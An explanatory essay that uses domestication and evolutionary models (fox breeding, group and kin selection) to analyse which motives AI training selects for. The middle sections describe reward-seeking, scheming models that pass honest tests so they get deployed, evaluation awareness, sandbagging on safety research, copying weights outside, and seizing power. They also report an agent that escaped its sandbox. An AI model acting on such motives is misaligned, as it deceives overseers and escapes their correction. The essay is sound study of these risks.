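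The foxes also changed in ways that nobody had selected for. *Human Social Evolution* lists floppy ears, curly tails, shorter legs and snouts, new coat patterns and less strictly seasonal mating. *Being a Dog* adds that the tame foxes had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood.

Biologists disagree about how many of these changes came from selection for tameness. The founding foxes came from a population that people had already bred in captivity for about 50 years. *Fear and Foxes* traces some of their ancestry to Prince Edward Island in Canada, whose foxes had beautiful fur and could reproduce in captivity. It calls the evidence for a general set of domestication traits "problematic".

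*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* compared the skulls of wild foxes, ordinary farmed foxes and tame farmed foxes. Wild skulls differed more from those of either farmed group than the two farmed groups differed from each other. Much of the change therefore probably came before 1959, although the samples were small. The title of *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* gives a rival explanation for the traits that domestic animals tend to share. (The neural crest is a group of cells in the embryo.)

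The fox experiment is therefore strong evidence that breeders can get the behaviour they select for, but weaker evidence about side effects. Unrewarded traits can spread in AI training too, so developers cannot assume they will get only what they reward. The gloved-hand test also measured behaviour rather than motive, and a fox can enjoy human company without wanting anything for the human's sake.

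Breeding may also leave older motives in place. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes an experiment on red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens. Birds from lines bred for less fear of humans were calmer but still motivated to perch and dust-bathe. Boudry also notes that cattle, sheep and pigs still struggle to survive after thousands of years of domestication. He thinks AI developers have an easier task because AI has no wild ancestor whose instincts they must remove. But language models learn from text by people who have those instincts, so they may not start without them.

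### Whether many selectors still amount to breeding

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI* that the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Boudry answered them in an essay and in a *PNAS* commentary, and they replied in *PNAS* in July 2026.

One of their objections is that AI has no central breeder. Anyone can download a model whose weights are public, modify it and share the result. In passages that Boudry quotes, they say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company might select for docility, but a platform that uses its model might then select for engagement or for evading filters, and attackers might select for skill at attacking.

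Boudry replies that domestication rarely had a central plan either. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs according to their own preferences. He thinks a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish and power-hungry, just as dogs have diverged into many breeds. Someone who breeds an AI system to be addictive may do great harm, as tobacco companies did with cigarettes, but the harm comes from a human aim. The July reply does not address this objection again.

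Boudry is right that having many breeders does not make selection blind. What their choices have in common matters more than how many breeders there are. Suppose that helping still lowers an agent's fitness by 1 unit, and that a share s of the people who copy agents reward helping with 3 units, while the rest ignore it. A helper then gains 3s − 1 units on average, so helping spreads only if more than a third of these people reward it.

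Breeders' differing preferences can also cancel out, while a trait that makes any breeder more likely to copy an agent spreads everywhere. Low running cost is a harmless example. Being hard to give up could spread in the same way, even if no breeder wanted an agent that people could not replace.

The two sides also disagree about how to classify current methods. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a research system that picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version and tests the result on two sets of programming tasks. Müller and colleagues present it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, so people still largely determine which agents reproduce.

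### Selecting for intelligence and for control

Boudry rejects Müller and colleagues' warning that selecting AI systems for intelligence could make them harder to control. He answers that decades of improvement have made computers far better at chess than any human, but no harder to control. He believes that a desire for self-preservation or dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. In July, Müller and colleagues restated their warning, saying that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse.

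Chess computers are a weak test of the objection. They can only choose moves, so getting better at chess gives them no new way to resist control. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that a chess program has no idea what it is or how it affects the world, and that many people expect developers to build systems with such awareness, because those systems would be more powerful. An organism also doesn't need intelligence to manipulate another. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

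Breeding for two traits also weakens the selection on each. Belyaev could keep the tamest 10% of his foxes because tameness was his only criterion. A breeder who also wanted intelligence could still keep 10% by accepting roughly the top 32% on each trait if the two were unrelated, since 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.1. If the more intelligent animals tended to be less tame, the breeder would have to lower the standard further to keep 10%.

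Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed companies to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Newer models have scored better on alignment tests, which is what breeding should produce if the tests measure the right thing.

### Breeders who see only outward behaviour

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry largely accepts the point Müller and colleagues made in July that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour. But he points out that the same was true of nearly all breeding until recently. People bred dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genetics. He and Friederich had already acknowledged that such breeding could go wrong, as when some potato varieties turned poisonous because a dormant gene became active again.

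Boudry's answer defends the comparison with breeding, because people can deliberately select for a trait without knowing how it works. It does less to show that this kind of breeding is safe for AI. A poisonous potato harms the people who eat it, but a company may run the same model for millions of users at once, and every copy would share the fault. An AI agent might also work out what its evaluators are looking for, whereas a fox does not know that its reaction to a gloved hand will decide whether it breeds.

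### Whether deception serves a model's interests

Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to explain it, AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers responding effectively. They do not rule out a catastrophe from deceptive AI that arises in some other way, but they deny that natural selection would be the cause.

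*Evolvable AI* cites deception that developers already see in language models, and hidden triggers that survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry thinks most of the apparent deception is storytelling. A model has learned from human text, so when given a scenario about a rogue AI, it writes what a rogue AI would plausibly do. Companies also retrain models that behave badly, so he expects deception to lower a model's fitness.

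Müller and colleagues answered in July that deception gives AI systems the same leverage whether it evolved or emerged from training. Boudry responded that deception in the biological sense must serve an interest. A moth whose wings mislead predators does not intend to deceive them, but the genes for those wings become more common when the deception works. He argues that a deployed language model has no such interest, because its spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

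Müller and colleagues are right that a person can be worse off after a model misleads them, whether or not the model had anything to gain. Boudry's point about interests also holds better after deployment than before it. If a deceptive answer scores well in training, the algorithm makes similar answers more likely, and a model that deceives its evaluators is more likely to be released. In both cases deception increases fitness, even if the model wants nothing. Retraining can reverse this only for deception that developers notice.

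Boudry also claims more broadly that today's AI systems have only narrow goals that depend on context, and that they would sit idle forever if nobody asked them for anything. One commenter on his essay replied that agents now pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this period is growing fast. Another cited an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an agent might act against its developers' wishes while carrying out a task, even if it has no drive to survive.

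### If AI systems went feral

Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves without human control would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich expect that many generations of competition among such systems would produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry thinks AI will probably escape human control at some point, through accident or malice, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Some AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments.

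Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about how close the danger is. *Evolvable AI* asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had undergone selection in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have controlled AI from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew the possible routes to a pandemic beforehand and could have restricted them with stricter rules, and that the same is true of AI.

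A commenter on Boudry's earlier essay suggested that a history of domestication would offer some protection even after AI systems escaped. Feral dogs descend from tame ones, and they are still more likely to lick people than to bite them. AI systems that developers had bred to be docile might also start out docile after escaping. But software can copy itself much faster than dogs can breed, so selection could quickly make the systems less docile.

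Boudry also doubts that feral AI would destroy humanity. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites usually need living hosts, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that AI systems could instead compete with people for resources that both need. Boudry notes one exception, since early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but he argues that those animals had no equivalent of domesticated AI on their side. That defence works only if breeding has kept the domesticated systems docile.

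Rana and Singh propose checking for the danger before release by asking, "Can this system become a lineage?" Their assessment covers whether the system can copy itself, pass on changes such as new memories or code, generate variation, come under selection pressure, and reach outside resources such as cloud computers. They would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and would require developers to record each system's ancestry.

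## The case that training favours agents that aim at being selected

Training, like breeding, can select only for what can be observed, and the same behaviour can come from different motives. Supporters of the fitness-seeking view argue that training favours some of these motives. For example, an agent that wants high reward will look for whatever earns it in every task, including tasks the developers score incorrectly. Much of the discussion uses the behavioural selection model, a framework by the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen.

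### The behavioural selection model

The model's basic unit is the cognitive pattern, the term Betley adopted for a computation within an AI that influences its actions. Some patterns are active only in certain contexts. For example, a cleaning robot might have one that makes it reach for rubbish when it sees some. A pattern's influence is how much it changes what the AI does. Researchers could estimate this by disabling the pattern and measuring how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change.

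Training gives a pattern in a network more or less influence depending on the consequences of the behaviour it causes. If reaching for rubbish earns a high reward, training strengthens the parts of the network that caused the reaching. We should therefore expect a trained AI to contain patterns whose behaviour led to their own selection.

Mallen uses "motivation" for a pattern that favours actions the AI believes will bring about a particular result. The result can be as trivial as closing every bracket in a program. Describing an AI this way helps predict its behaviour but does not imply that the AI has feelings or that its network contains a goal-like structure.

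In the model, the motives an AI ends up with depend on both selection and how readily each motive arises. Mallen compares the second factor to the prior in Bayesian statistics, the probability one gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence.

### From an action to lasting influence

Mallen draws the selection process as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. His example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of automated tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second neural network that judges its work. The main path, slightly simplified, is:

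action → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

Reward leads to influence in deployment because the training algorithm strengthens the patterns behind high-reward actions, and the deployed model keeps those patterns. Deployment here means the time when the AI does useful work, inside or outside the company.

To estimate how fit a motive is, we can find its target on the graph and ask whether an agent that pursued this target well would also cause its own selection. Suppose code earns one point for passing each of 10 tests, one of which is faulty, and up to 5 more points from a reward model. An agent that wants to write correct code might pass 9 tests and get 3 points from the reward model, for a total of 12. An agent that wants reward would also satisfy the faulty test and add comments that the reward model scores highly, for a total of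 perhaps 10 + 4 = 14, so training would favour its motive.

A motive can be fit even if its target does not cause selection. Suppose the company records each reward in a log file, and an agent wants the numbers in the file to be high. If its best option is to pass more tests, it will raise both the logged number and the reward used in training. If it learns to edit the file, the number will rise but the agent's fitness will not. The fitness of this motive therefore depends on what the agent can do.

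### Fitness-seekers, schemers and patchworks

Three families of motive have the highest possible fitness on this graph.

Fitness-seekers want, for its own sake, either to be selected or to obtain a close cause of selection. For example, a reward-seeker wants reward, while an influence-seeker wants to keep its influence on the AI's behaviour and would give up some reward to do so.

Schemers want something that being selected would help them achieve later. The theorem-proving agent has a reason to score well in training, just as it has a reason to acquire computers, because a deployed agent can prove more theorems than a discarded one. A schemer's goal may vary with context. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, for example, has occasionally schemed to protect animal welfare in some situations and to avoid long-term harm in others.

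Patchworks, which Mallen calls kludges, combine many narrower drives that together earn high reward in the training tasks. One drive might be to pass tests when writing code, and another to please the reader in conversation. Anthropic researchers found a fairly natural example in a model that tried to exploit flaws in the reward when coding but behaved well in chat.

An ideal member of any of these families would write the program that scores 14, so we cannot tell the families apart by their scores. Their behaviour may differ once circumstances change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin, and nobody could see the difference while the coin stayed in the same place.

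Developers could try to create such a difference on purpose with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful. The table shows roughly what each kind of agent would do if it understood its situation.

| Motive | Honest test | Chance to seize power after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Takes the reward | Probably acts as if a grader might be watching |
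| Influence-seeker | Refuses, so that developers will deploy it | Probably does what keeps it in use |
| Schemer | Refuses, for the same reason | Takes the chance if this serves its goal |
| Patchwork | Depends on its drives | Depends on its drives |
| Wish to help people | Refuses | Declines, and goes on helping |

Mallen considers fitness-seekers easier to control than schemers because fitness-seekers will probably keep responding to whatever selection pressures they meet in deployment. They are still not safe, since an agent that wants reward might overpower people to secure it if it had the chance.

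The predictions for patchworks are the least certain. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied over 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features helped drive the agents' behaviour in these environments, so knowing the reward may not be enough to predict how a patchwork will generalise.

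### Where self-preservation fits

An influence-seeker comes closest to having a basic drive to survive, but it wants its pattern to keep shaping behaviour, which is different from wanting one running copy to continue. It might accept the shutdown of a copy if this made developers more likely to keep the model.

A schemer values survival only as a means to its goal. It might risk its place in deployment by copying its weights to an outside computer, or by deliberately doing poor work on safety research, if it expected this to serve that goal better. A schemer that takes such risks is no longer maximally fit. It may also mistake a trap set by developers for a real opportunity and lose its influence.

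A reward-seeker that cares only about its current task has a reason to avoid interruption until it gets the reward, but no reason to protect itself afterwards. An agent with a patchwork of drives might have an even narrower one, such as a drive to keep a program running until its tests finish.

Drexler argued that training should not produce a survival drive by default, because the training objective does not include the system's persistence. Mallen's model is compatible with that, since patterns persist in it when their behaviour earns reward, whether or not they aim to. But under the model, training could favour such a drive anyway, because an agent that wanted to keep its influence would have a reason to score well.

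### When a wish to help people is equally fit

In the earlier model of users and fake helpers, fakes died out once users caught more than a third of them. Those fakes could not change their behaviour, but a reward-seeker can. Suppose a grader replaces the users during training. Real help earns 2 points of reward, and fake help earns 3 if it fools the grader and nothing otherwise.

If the grader catches fewer than a third of the fakes, faking earns more points on average than helping, so training favours a reward-seeker over an agent that wants to help. If the grader catches more than a third, a reward-seeker that understands the odds will also help. Both agents then earn 2 points, so training favours neither.

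Better grading can therefore make a wish to help as fit as reward-seeking, but not fitter. Any weak spot in the grading restores the reward-seeker's advantage. If a tenth of the tasks have no effective checks and the reward-seeker can tell which ones, it will earn 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 points on average, while the real helper earns 2.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about agents that learn from experience how to resolve conflicts between their objectives. Selection on their behaviour aligns them with people only as far as the selecting environment rewards appropriate conduct.

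A wish to help could be maximally fit for the same reason as scheming. An agent that wanted to do good in deployment would have reason to score as highly as possible in training, even by exploiting faulty tests, so that its values survived. Its motives might be altruistic, but developers who disagreed with it about what was good would struggle to correct it.

A helpful agent might also come to believe, mistakenly, that the developers want hard-coded answers if it loses reward for refusing to write a faulty test's expected output into the program. It could then earn as much reward as a reward-seeker while still trying to help. If the developers convinced both agents that hard-coding was unwelcome, only the helpful one would have a reason to stop.

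Developers also select among models. Before release, they test each model in ways that do not affect its reward, and they retrain or discard it if they dislike the results. A reward-seeker that fails such a test is less likely to be selected, which favours agents that want to help. But schemers and influence-seekers will also try to pass, because they want to be deployed. If developers repeatedly train against the tests, they may teach the model to recognise an evaluation and behave well during it. Mallen thinks this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

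### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The behavioural selection model identifies which motives are fit, but it does not predict which of several fit motives will win. *Physics of RL*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, addresses part of this problem with a mathematical toy model. It sorts a model's attempts at each task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that do not. Three quantities then determine which kind of attempt takes over:

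- Skill gap: how much better the model does when it reasons about reward. If it succeeds 80% of the time with such reasoning and 50% without, the gap is 0.3.
- Learnability: how fast each approach improves with practice.
- Transfer: how much training in one environment (a task or a type of task) changes the model's habits and skills in others.

If there were no learning or transfer, this would be the replicator equation for two types. The share p of attempts that involve reasoning about reward would grow at a rate of p(1 − p) times the skill gap. Growth would be slow while such attempts are rare, speed up as they become more common, then slow again as they become nearly universal.

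The gap eventually closes, though, because the toy model assumes that both approaches can reach a perfect score. In a single environment, reward-seeking can still come to dominate if it starts with an advantage and the ordinary approach is slow to catch up, or if the two start level and reward-seeking improves much faster. Otherwise the ordinary approach catches up while reward-seeking is still rare, and training then stops favouring reward-seeking. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) summarises the framework by saying that a well-rewarded behaviour becomes more skilful and strengthens the motive behind it at the expense of other motives.

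More varied training can change which agents are selected. A trick for one kind of puzzle may be useless elsewhere, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards could help in every environment.

A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that in one environment, reward-seeking's early advantage triples its odds before the gap closes, taking it from 1% of attempts to about 3%. Now suppose there are 50 such environments, ordinary skills do not transfer between them, and each environment passes on a tenth of its push towards reward-seeking to each of the others. The push in every environment is then 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as strong. The odds rise by a factor of 3^5.9, or about 650, which takes reward-seeking from 1% of attempts to about 87%.

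In the essay's calculations, reward-seeking can start from a lower probability and still take over if there are enough environments. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor. Simulations in which environments differed in their similarity, difficulty and starting habits gave the same general result. These simulations were based on the assumptions that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills.

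The conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions. *Physics of RL* calls several of its simplifications unrealistic, including the assumption that learning to do a task better without reasoning about reward doesn't improve the model's performance when it does reason about reward. If that learning improved performance in both cases, reward-seeking would take over more easily.

Other changes would make reward-seeking less likely. One commenter pointed out that the model leaves out how much training it takes to learn a skill. If reasoning about reward helps only an agent that already has the ordinary skill, then improving that skill might be a better use of training. The commenter also noted that arithmetic transfers well across environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should therefore favour many general abilities, and an honest general habit such as reading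 the instructions carefully might spread for the same reason.

The essay proposes testing the model on small language models. Researchers would first train a language model so that it reasoned about reward fairly often and gained an advantage from doing so in some environments. They would then use reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and measure how much this reasoning and the model's skills transferred to others. They would also check whether adding environments let reward-seeking become dominant even if it was less common at the start.

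### Trait Selection Decomposition

On 3 December 2026, Apollo Research published a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors. The co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. The framework quantifies how much each training pressure contributed to a change in how often a model shows some trait, such as reasoning about its grader.

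Its purpose is to replace verbal arguments with measurements that people on different sides can compare. Developers can't tell what to change just from seeing that a misaligned trait has become more common, but they might be able to if they know which pressure caused the increase.

The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This agrees with the toy model. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on language models trained with several reinforcement-learning setups and report that it held. Such tests can show that the accounting is accurate for traits researchers can measure, but they are weaker evidence about hidden motives, since a model might seek reward without writing down any reasoning about it.

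Knowing which traits are rewarded is not always enough to predict which traits training will strengthen. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to track traits that nobody rewards but that spread because they are correlated with reward. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) derives conditions under which a model's answers get longer at the start of training even though longer answers to the same prompt receive less reward.

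### Earning reward without thinking about it

A common objection to the fitness-seeking view is that a policy can earn reward without representing it. *Physics of RL* accepts this. In the extreme case, a model could memorise a good action for every training situation and never use the concept of reward.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward-hacking means getting high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would get high reward and acting on the answer. In a well-known example, a simulated boat that learned to spin in circles was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. A language model might consider cheating on a coding task, decide that the grader would probably notice, and write an honest program. This is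 reward-seeking without reward-hacking, and it is also instrumental cooperation.

The objection therefore defeats any claim that reinforcement learning must produce reward-seekers. The boat could not have become one however long it trained. Language models are trained on text about graders and training, so they can at least reason about reward, and *Physics of RL* cites cases in which such reasoning emerged unplanned. Results so far conflict on how common it has become. Højmark and colleagues found that it increased during the training of an OpenAI model, while vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in an open model.

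### Counting motives

Some people argue that scheming is likely because almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to do what training rewards, whereas only a few motives count as fitness-seeking. Mallen lists this argument among the reasons to expect schemers. A commenter objected that counting possible motives proves nothing unless one also knows how likely a neural network is to learn each of them.

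The objection is correct. Suppose there are 1,000 possible scheming goals, each with a one-in-a-million chance of arising, and one reward-seeking motive with a 1% chance. The scheming goals then have a combined chance of only 0.1%, a tenth of the reward-seeking motive's. With different probabilities, scheming could be more likely than reward-seeking.

The prior also depends on how much of the network a motive takes up and how much reasoning it requires. A single general goal may take up less of the network than many separate drives, which favours schemers and fitness-seekers over patchworks. But narrow drives are faster to act on, because the agent can skip the reasoning that connects its goal to the task. Schemers need the most reasoning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a schemer has to keep some way of noticing when fitness no longer serves its goal. If training never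 uses that part of the network, it may gradually disappear, leaving an agent that seeks only fitness.

A model's motives also depend on its earlier training. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the cheats that would have raised their reward, so they stay close to what they learned from human text. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out more generally that reward can act only on motives the model has tried out. A model that loses reward for a crude cheat early on may never discover a subtle version that would have worked.

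If two motives produce identical behaviour, the reward cannot separate them. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows that the motives' initial influence can then determine which one drives the behaviour after training. Under the replicator equation, if a wish to help and a scheming motive always earned the same reward, and the wish to help began 10 times as influential, it would still be 10 times as influential at the end. Standard gradient training does not preserve such ratios exactly. This is still one of the model's more hopeful implications, because developers may be able to make helpful motives common before reinforcement learning begins, for instance by training an AI on descriptions of the character they want it to have.

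### Reflection on goals

The behavioural selection model also leaves out what an agent might conclude by thinking about its own goals. A person can decide that a desire is not worth having, and a capable AI might do the same. One commenter expected such reflection to be among the main influences on powerful AI systems' motives. Mallen agreed that it might even be the dominant one and said he wished he had made this clearer.

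Selection still has some influence on a reflective agent while training continues. If the agent's conclusions lead it to act in ways that earn less reward, the algorithm will weaken the patterns that produced those conclusions, unless the agent anticipates this and behaves as its trainers want. This influence ends when training does, so an agent that keeps working for months afterwards might revise its goals many times with no reward to reverse the changes.

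Agents could also influence each other through a shared memory. If many copies of a model read from and write to it, ideas that get copied often will spread among them, whether or not those ideas would have earned reward in training. Mallen compares this with human culture, which he thinks explains a large part of what people want today. Current AI systems tend to become incoherent over very long tasks, so he expects such processes to matter more as systems become more stable. He considers his model most useful for predicting AI motives in the short to medium term.

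## The case that cooperation depends on who shares the gains

In the views described so far, an agent that helps people must usually get something in return from whoever does the selecting. According to the shared-gains view, selection does not inherently favour selfishness or altruism. Helping can also spread if its benefits go to others that carry the same trait. The outcome depends on who interacts with whom, who receives the benefits, and who competes for places in the next generation.

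Biologists took decades to work out that cooperation depends on who shares the gains, and they still argue about how to describe it. Their argument is relevant to AI because developers can select single agents or whole teams, and that choice can change which behaviour spreads.

### Early group selection and its critics

Darwin mostly explained traits by their benefits to individuals. But he briefly considered whether self-sacrifice among early humans had spread because it helped their groups, according to Samir Okasha's essay for Oxford University Press, *Kin selection, group selection and altruism* (2015). Many later biologists explained behaviour by its benefit to the group or the species without asking how such behaviour could survive selection within the group.

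In 1962, V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their breeding because groups that failed to do so would exhaust their food and starve. Lecture slides from the University of Utah give the example of the red-shafted flicker, a woodpecker that normally lays 8 to 10 eggs. When an experimenter kept removing one female's eggs in 1887, she laid 71 in 72 days. On Wynne-Edwards's theory, flickers usually lay fewer eggs than they can because this benefits the group.

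George Williams replied in 1966 that biologists should not appeal to group selection when selection on individuals explains the same facts more simply. A flicker could hardly feed 71 chicks, for example, so a smaller clutch may leave her with more surviving young. John Maynard Smith had already asked in 1964 when group selection could work. He imagined mice that founded colonies in separate haystacks, bred there for a while and then mixed. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, recount that group selection in such models seemed to require small groups, little migration, close relatedness within groups, and whole groups that died out or reproduced at different rates. Without these conditions, selfish individuals would invade altruistic groups and take over.

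Hamilton's rule offered an explanation of altruism that did not seem to need group selection, and for a time most biologists dropped the idea. Hamilton was less dismissive. In 1975 he used the Price equation to split selection into between-group and within-group parts, and found that the result agreed with his theory.

David Sloan Wilson revived group selection at about the same time, in a more modest form. His "trait groups" are sets of individuals, such as caterpillars that share a leaf, that affect each other's fitness through a particular trait. These groups need not last long or have clear borders. Wilson accepted that altruists do worse than the selfish members of their own group. But groups with more altruists might produce enough extra offspring to make up for this, provided the groups sometimes mixed and re-formed.

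### Altruism that falls in every group but rises overall

Suppose two groups have 10 members each, with 8 altruists in one and 2 in the other. Each altruist gives up 1 unit of fitness to produce 3 units, which all 10 members of its group, including itself, share equally. A member's fitness is therefore a baseline of 1, plus 3 times its group's share of altruists, minus 1 if it is an altruist.

| | Group with 8 altruists | Group with 2 altruists | Both groups |
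|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness of an altruist | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.04 (average) |
| Fitness of a non-altruist | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.96 (average) |
| Altruists' offspring | 19.2 | 1.2 | 20.4 |
| Non-altruists' offspring | 6.8 | 12.8 | 19.6 |
| Share of altruists before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of altruists after | 73.8% | 8.6% | 51% |

Altruists' share falls within each group but rises in the whole population, because the first group, where most altruists live, has 26 offspring while the second has 14. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

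The Price equation splits the rise of one percentage point into a between-group part and a within-group part. The covariance between a group's share of altruists and its average fitness is 0.18. Dividing this by the population's average fitness of 2 gives a between-group part of +0.09. Within each group, the covariance between altruism and fitness is −0.16, and the same division gives a within-group part of −0.08.

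Hamilton's rule gives the same verdict without treating the groups as units. The average altruist lives in a group that is 68% altruist, and the average non-altruist in one that is 32% altruist. The difference, 0.36, is r. Since 0.36 × 3 = 1.08, which is more than the cost of 1, altruism spreads. (This version counts the altruist among those it helps. If we leave it out, the cost becomes 0.7, the benefit 2.7 and r about 0.29, but altruism still spreads.)

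The outcome depends on how the altruists are distributed between the groups. If the groups start with 7 and 3 altruists instead, r falls to 0.16 and the altruists' overall share drops from 50% to 43.5%.

The gain also doesn't last if the groups never mix. If the original two groups kept growing, altruists would reach about 53% of the population after two generations, then fall to about 43% after four as non-altruists took over the first group. Mixing can prevent this only if altruists end up together again more often than they would by chance.

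### Whether kin and group selection are the same process

Most biologists regard the two accounts as mathematically equivalent. Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, explain that both require assortment and can be derived from the same equation. In the example, the group calculation gives 0.09 − 0.08 = 0.01. The kin calculation takes the net advantage of altruism, 0.36 × 3 − 1 = 0.08, multiplies it by the variance of the trait, 0.25, and divides by the average fitness, 2, which also gives 0.01. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* likewise describes the two accounts as different perspectives on the same evolutionary process.

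Even so, few specialists think that equivalence settles the matter. Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies of models of social evolution, of which 68 discussed equivalence in substance. Only 12 affirmed it without qualification and only 3 rejected it. The other 53 said that it depended on the case or that equivalent equations could still explain different things. (One author did all the classifying, so the exact counts could shift a little.)

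Okasha thinks the equivalence is only formal. In his Oxford University Press essay, he uses Richard Dawkins's example of grey squirrels displacing red ones. The grey group succeeds and the red group declines, but this could be just a side effect of individual grey squirrels doing better. The usual equations are only statistical, so they cannot distinguish such a side effect from success caused by some feature of the group.

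Suppose the trait in the two-group example instead adds 1 to its bearer's fitness and does nothing for anyone else. The group with 8 bearers still outgrows the group with 2, and the Price equation attributes 36% of the total selection to the between-group part, even though no individual has affected any other.

An alternative method, contextual analysis, avoids this mistake by testing whether the make-up of the group still affects an individual's fitness after accounting for the individual's own trait. But Kramer and Meunier point out that it can indicate group selection even when every group has the same number of offspring, because an individual's success may depend on how it compares with the rest of its group.

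Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, sees the controversy as a normal result of causal analysis, because people can always divide a total effect into causes in more than one way, and they choose a way that suits their goals.

Kramer and Meunier suggest that kin selection may describe the causes of cooperation better when individuals meet briefly in pairs, because fitness then belongs primarily to individuals. Multilevel selection may be better when a group's members succeed or fail together. By that test, a company that copies or discards whole teams of AI agents is practising group selection, while kin selection better describes agents that meet once in an online market. Kin selection is more general in one respect, since it does not require everyone to belong to exactly one group, but some critics say it cannot account for the long-term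 effects of groups splitting, merging and dying out at different times.

### The dispute over inclusive fitness

A more heated argument began when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson published *The evolution of eusociality* (2010). In eusocial species, such as ants and some bees, some individuals give up much or all of their reproduction to raise the offspring of others. Biologists had usually explained this with inclusive fitness, which adds up the effects of an individual's behaviour on its own reproduction and on others', weighting each effect by relatedness. Nowak and his co-authors argued that ordinary models of natural selection, with a precise description of the population's structure, were simpler and better.

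More than 130 biologists signed a reply. Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011), in *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, pointed to work on sex ratios, where the theory has explained up to 96% of the variation across species. The average for studies in ecology and evolution is 5.4%. They added that the theory explains why eusociality has evolved only in monogamous lineages. (If a mother mates with one male, her offspring are full siblings.)

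Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2011), in *Nowak et al. reply*, answered that they had never called relatedness unimportant. They objected to the method, and said they knew of no study that had calculated inclusive fitness exactly for an animal population and then tested the result.

Nowak and colleagues also said that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", while their critics said that it always does. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, show that both statements are correct, because the two sides defined costs and benefits differently. If the cost and benefit are fixed payoffs, such as 1 and 3, the rule is exact only when payoffs add up, whereas if they are statistical averages over the whole population, the rule is always true. Most researchers in the field use a third version, an approximation that works when selection is weak.

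The always-true version of the rule is satisfied by average costs and benefits that change as altruists become more common. With the earlier payoffs of 11, 5, 20 and 0, help is worth 15 to a selfish partner and costs the helper 5, but it is worth only 11 to an altruistic partner and costs 9. If r is 0.5, between the two thresholds for these payoffs, someone who measured the averages while altruism was rare might wrongly expect it to take over.

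Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, also notes that researchers can calculate these averages only after they know how the trait's frequency changed, so the rule in this form predicts nothing new.

van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, offers a way out. He derives a whole family of rules, with extra terms for effects that do not add up. Every rule in the family is always true, so truth alone cannot be a reason to prefer one. Researchers should choose between them as statisticians choose between models, by checking which fits the data. One sign of a good choice is that the costs and benefits stay the same as the population changes. The simple rule passes this test in the two-group example, where an altruist always pays 1 and produces 3. Whether it would pass for real AI agents is an empirical question, and teams in which one careless member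 can ruin everyone's work probably need the extra terms.

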